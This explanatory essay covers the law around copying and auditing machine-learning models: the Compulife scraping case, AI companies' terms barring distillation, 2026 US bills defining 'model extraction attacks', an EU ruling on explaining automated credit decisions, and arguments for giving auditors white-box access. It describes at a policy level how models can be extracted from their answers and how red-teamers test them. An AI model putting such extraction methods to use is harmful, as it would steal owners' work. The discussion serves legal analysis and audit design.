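Compulife sells access to a database of life insurance quotes, and anyone can look up single quotes on a public website. According to Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Compulife Software Inc. v. Newman*, the company claimed that a competitor had lied and hacked its way into the system and stolen its data. Part of the dispute concerned a bot that collected more than 43 million quotes. In 2020, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama set aside a judgment in the competitor's favour. Looking up quotes by hand would generally be lawful, according to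 the law firm Proskauer, but using automated tools to copy large portions of the database could be improper under Florida law. The trial court later found the scraping improper and awarded compensatory and punitive damages, according to the Center's *Compulife Software Inc. v. Moses Newman*. The appeals court upheld the trade secret finding in 2024.

The Compulife ruling doesn't apply directly to models. Compulife's secret was its collection of quotes, so anyone who copied enough quotes had copied the secret. A model's owner sells the model's answers but keeps its parameters secret, so an attacker has to infer the parameters from the answers.

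The number of queries is also a poor guide to harm. A thief needs three queries to copy the lender's model, while an auditor of a language model that returns only text might need about 12 million to measure which sentences affect its answers. A court that judged by volume alone would treat the auditor more harshly than the thief. How a person got access may be better evidence, since misrepresentation is improper in itself. That could count against the users of the fraudulent accounts Anthropic alleged in 2026, but also against an auditor who poses as an ordinary customer to hide the audit from the owner.

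### Terms of service

Contracts often forbid what trade secret law allows. In 2025, the terms of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all barred customers from using their services to develop competing models. OpenAI's terms also prohibited attempts to discover the underlying components of its models, which seems to include recovering a model's final layer. The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*, from April 2026, describes distillation as tolerated for training smaller, less advanced systems but as a breach of the companies' terms when used to replicate a leading model without permission.

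A readable surrogate, such as a decision tree fitted to a chatbot's ratings of job applications, hardly competes with the chatbot. OpenAI's business terms of November 2023 expressly let customers train classifiers on its models' output if they didn't distribute the classifiers or make them commercially available to others. An auditor relying on that exception could have built the tree but not published it.

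Breaking these terms is usually a private matter between the company and the customer, and the company can close the account or sue for breach of contract. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), researchers wanted to create fictitious accounts on hiring websites to test for discrimination, although the sites' terms prohibited false information. A federal court in Washington held that this would not be a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. The decision didn't require the websites to let the researchers in.

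Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, argue that the threat of losing an account or being sued discourages independent safety research. Some companies run access programmes for researchers, but they choose who takes part and can favour those they expect to be friendly. The paper proposes two voluntary commitments by AI companies:

- A legal safe harbour, in which the company promises not to sue researchers who test its models in good faith and follow its rules for disclosing problems.
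- A technical safe harbour, in which it also promises not to suspend their accounts. Independent bodies such as universities could vet the researchers, or the company could give suspended researchers a fair appeal.

Both would help an auditor who looks for dangerous answers or unequal treatment. It is less clear whether they would help an auditor who trains a surrogate, because the proposal is about testing, and a company could still object to a new model built from its model's answers. An attacker could also pose as a researcher, so researchers would have to be vetted carefully.

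### American bills on distillation

Two bills before the US Congress would attach sanctions to some breaches of these terms. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), introduced on 15 April, defines a "model extraction attack" as the unauthorised extraction of a closed model's capabilities to replicate, develop, train or improve another AI model. It must also meet at least one of three conditions:

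- It gets around access controls, identity checks or geographic restrictions.
- It uses fraudulent, misrepresented or unauthorised credentials.
- It violates terms that specifically prohibit using the model's outputs to build or improve another model.

The definition distinguishes between two audits that would look the same to the lender. An auditor who sends 738 random applications and calculates an approval rate has not built another model. If the auditor fits a decision tree to the same 738 answers, the tree might count as another AI model, a term the bill doesn't define. The lender's terms could then make the audit an attack.

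The bill would also let officials infer a person's purpose from the volume and pattern of queries, their concentration on particular capabilities, coordinated use of several accounts, and the timing of the queries relative to another model's development. A large audit of one narrow task could show the first two signs.

Neither this bill as introduced nor the U.S. Senate's *Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts Act of 2026* (2026), known as the BLADE Act, has a separate exemption for research or auditing. Both exclude training that complies with the owner's terms or has the owner's permission. An owner who doesn't want an audit can withhold permission, though FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the House bill, presents the exclusion as protection for legitimate research. Maldonado, in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, supports action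 against large-scale copying but considers the definition too broad because it depends on companies' terms of service. Toner (2026), a former member of OpenAI's board, told the Senate that distillation can be a legitimate research practice when researchers aren't building a commercial competitor. A test based on that distinction would protect most auditors without requiring the owner's permission.

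These two bills would not criminalise ordinary academic benchmarking, which the Center for Data Innovation warns could be an inadvertent effect of laws against distillation. They target foreign persons, and their criminal penalties are for breaking the resulting sanctions, not for querying a model. The proposed public list of attackers could not include an American university, but it could conceivably include a European one, because the definition of an "entity of concern" includes any foreign person who carries out a model extraction attack, whatever their country.

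The bills differ in how much choice they leave the government. Under the House bill, a committee of agencies would vote on whether to add identified attackers to the Entity List, which restricts exports to listed companies, and the president could freeze the attackers' American assets. The Senate bill would require both measures unless the president certified that a waiver was in the national interest.

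The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version of its bill by 43 votes to 0 on 22 April. The next day the White House issued a memorandum on foreign distillation campaigns, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. The Senate bill went to the Banking Committee on 5 August. *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that in October lawmakers from both parties proposed another bill, which would have the standards agency NIST develop guidance against these attacks. But by mid-October the government had not put any Chinese model company on the Entity List over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026). The House bill was apparently still not law on 15 November, when *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen,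 2026) urged the federal government to pass it.

### What a refused customer is owed

European data protection law gives people affected by a model a right to information that the owner's terms can't simply remove. The Court of Justice of the European Union considered the scope of this right in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her credit too poor. Dun & Bradstreet told her only that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight, and the score it disclosed to her suggested very good credit.

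The Austrian data protection authority ordered the firm to explain, and the firm went to court, claiming a trade secret. It lost in 2019, but the city of Vienna refused to enforce the ruling because it thought the firm had already told her enough. The Viennese court that heard CK's challenge appointed an expert, who thought she should receive at least:

- the personal data used in the assessment
- the mathematical formula
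- the value assigned to her for each factor
- the exact intervals within which different data get the same value.

To let her check this information, the expert also wanted the firm to list scores calculated by the same rule over one year. Together, these disclosures would have provided much of what was needed to copy the model. Someone with the formula and the intervals would still need the value for each interval, but might be able to work those out from other people's scores if the list also described those people.

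The Court of Justice decided in February 2025 that CK had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles the firm had actually applied to her data. The firm had to enable her to understand which of her data it had used, and explain why the real assessment differed from the score it had shown her. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step in the calculation would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The firm couldn't use the model's complexity to justify giving no explanation.

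The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her to what extent a change in her data would have led to a different result. The Swiss legal commentary CDBF connects this passage with counterfactual explanations. Such an explanation is much easier to use than a formula, but it may not keep the model secret, since a single exact counterfactual revealed the second invented lender's whole boundary.

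Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if doing so would reveal a trade secret. The Court ruled that EU law doesn't allow such a blanket exception. A firm that claims a trade secret must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in that case and decides how much the person may see. The authority's staff have a duty of secrecy, so they can check the formula without publishing it. Within two weeks of the ruling, Austria's authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), wrote to the trade body for financial service providers about it.

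The right belongs to the person whose data the firm processed, and it covers decisions made solely by automated means that have legal or similarly significant effects. An auditor can't use it to demand everyone's results. The auditor could ask volunteers to request explanations and share them, but the volunteers might not be representative, and each explanation would describe only one case.

### Regulators and the limits of query access

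The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission wider powers over general-purpose models, a category that includes large language models. Under Article 92, the Commission can evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, or to judge whether the provider complies with the Act when the documents it has requested are not enough. It can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code, through a programming interface or other technical means. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These enforcement powers took effect in August 2026.

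An outside auditor can't invoke Article 92, although the Commission could hire one. Article 92 also doesn't apply to a bank's ordinary credit model, because that is not a general-purpose model.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors need access to more than a model's answers. White-box access lets them examine the model's parameters, internal activations and gradients, while "outside-the-box" access gives them information such as training data, documentation and the developer's own test results. With queries alone, an auditor has to look for rare failures largely by trial and error. Gradients show which changes to an input are most likely to cause a failure, and further training can reveal abilities that a model doesn't normally display. An auditor who sees only answers also can't easily tell whether a refusal comes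 from the model or from a separate filter.

The argument for white-box access is strongest for hidden abilities, rare failures and the reasons behind an answer, and weaker for approval rates, which an auditor can estimate well from random queries. White-box access also increases the risk of theft, since an auditor who can download the parameters has a perfect copy of the model. Casper and colleagues propose letting auditors work on the developer's computers, with secure rooms for more sensitive work and confidentiality agreements like those that financial auditors sign. They also want auditors to report what access they had, because finding no dangerous behaviour through queries alone is weaker evidence of safety than finding none when auditors could also use the model's gradients and retrain it.
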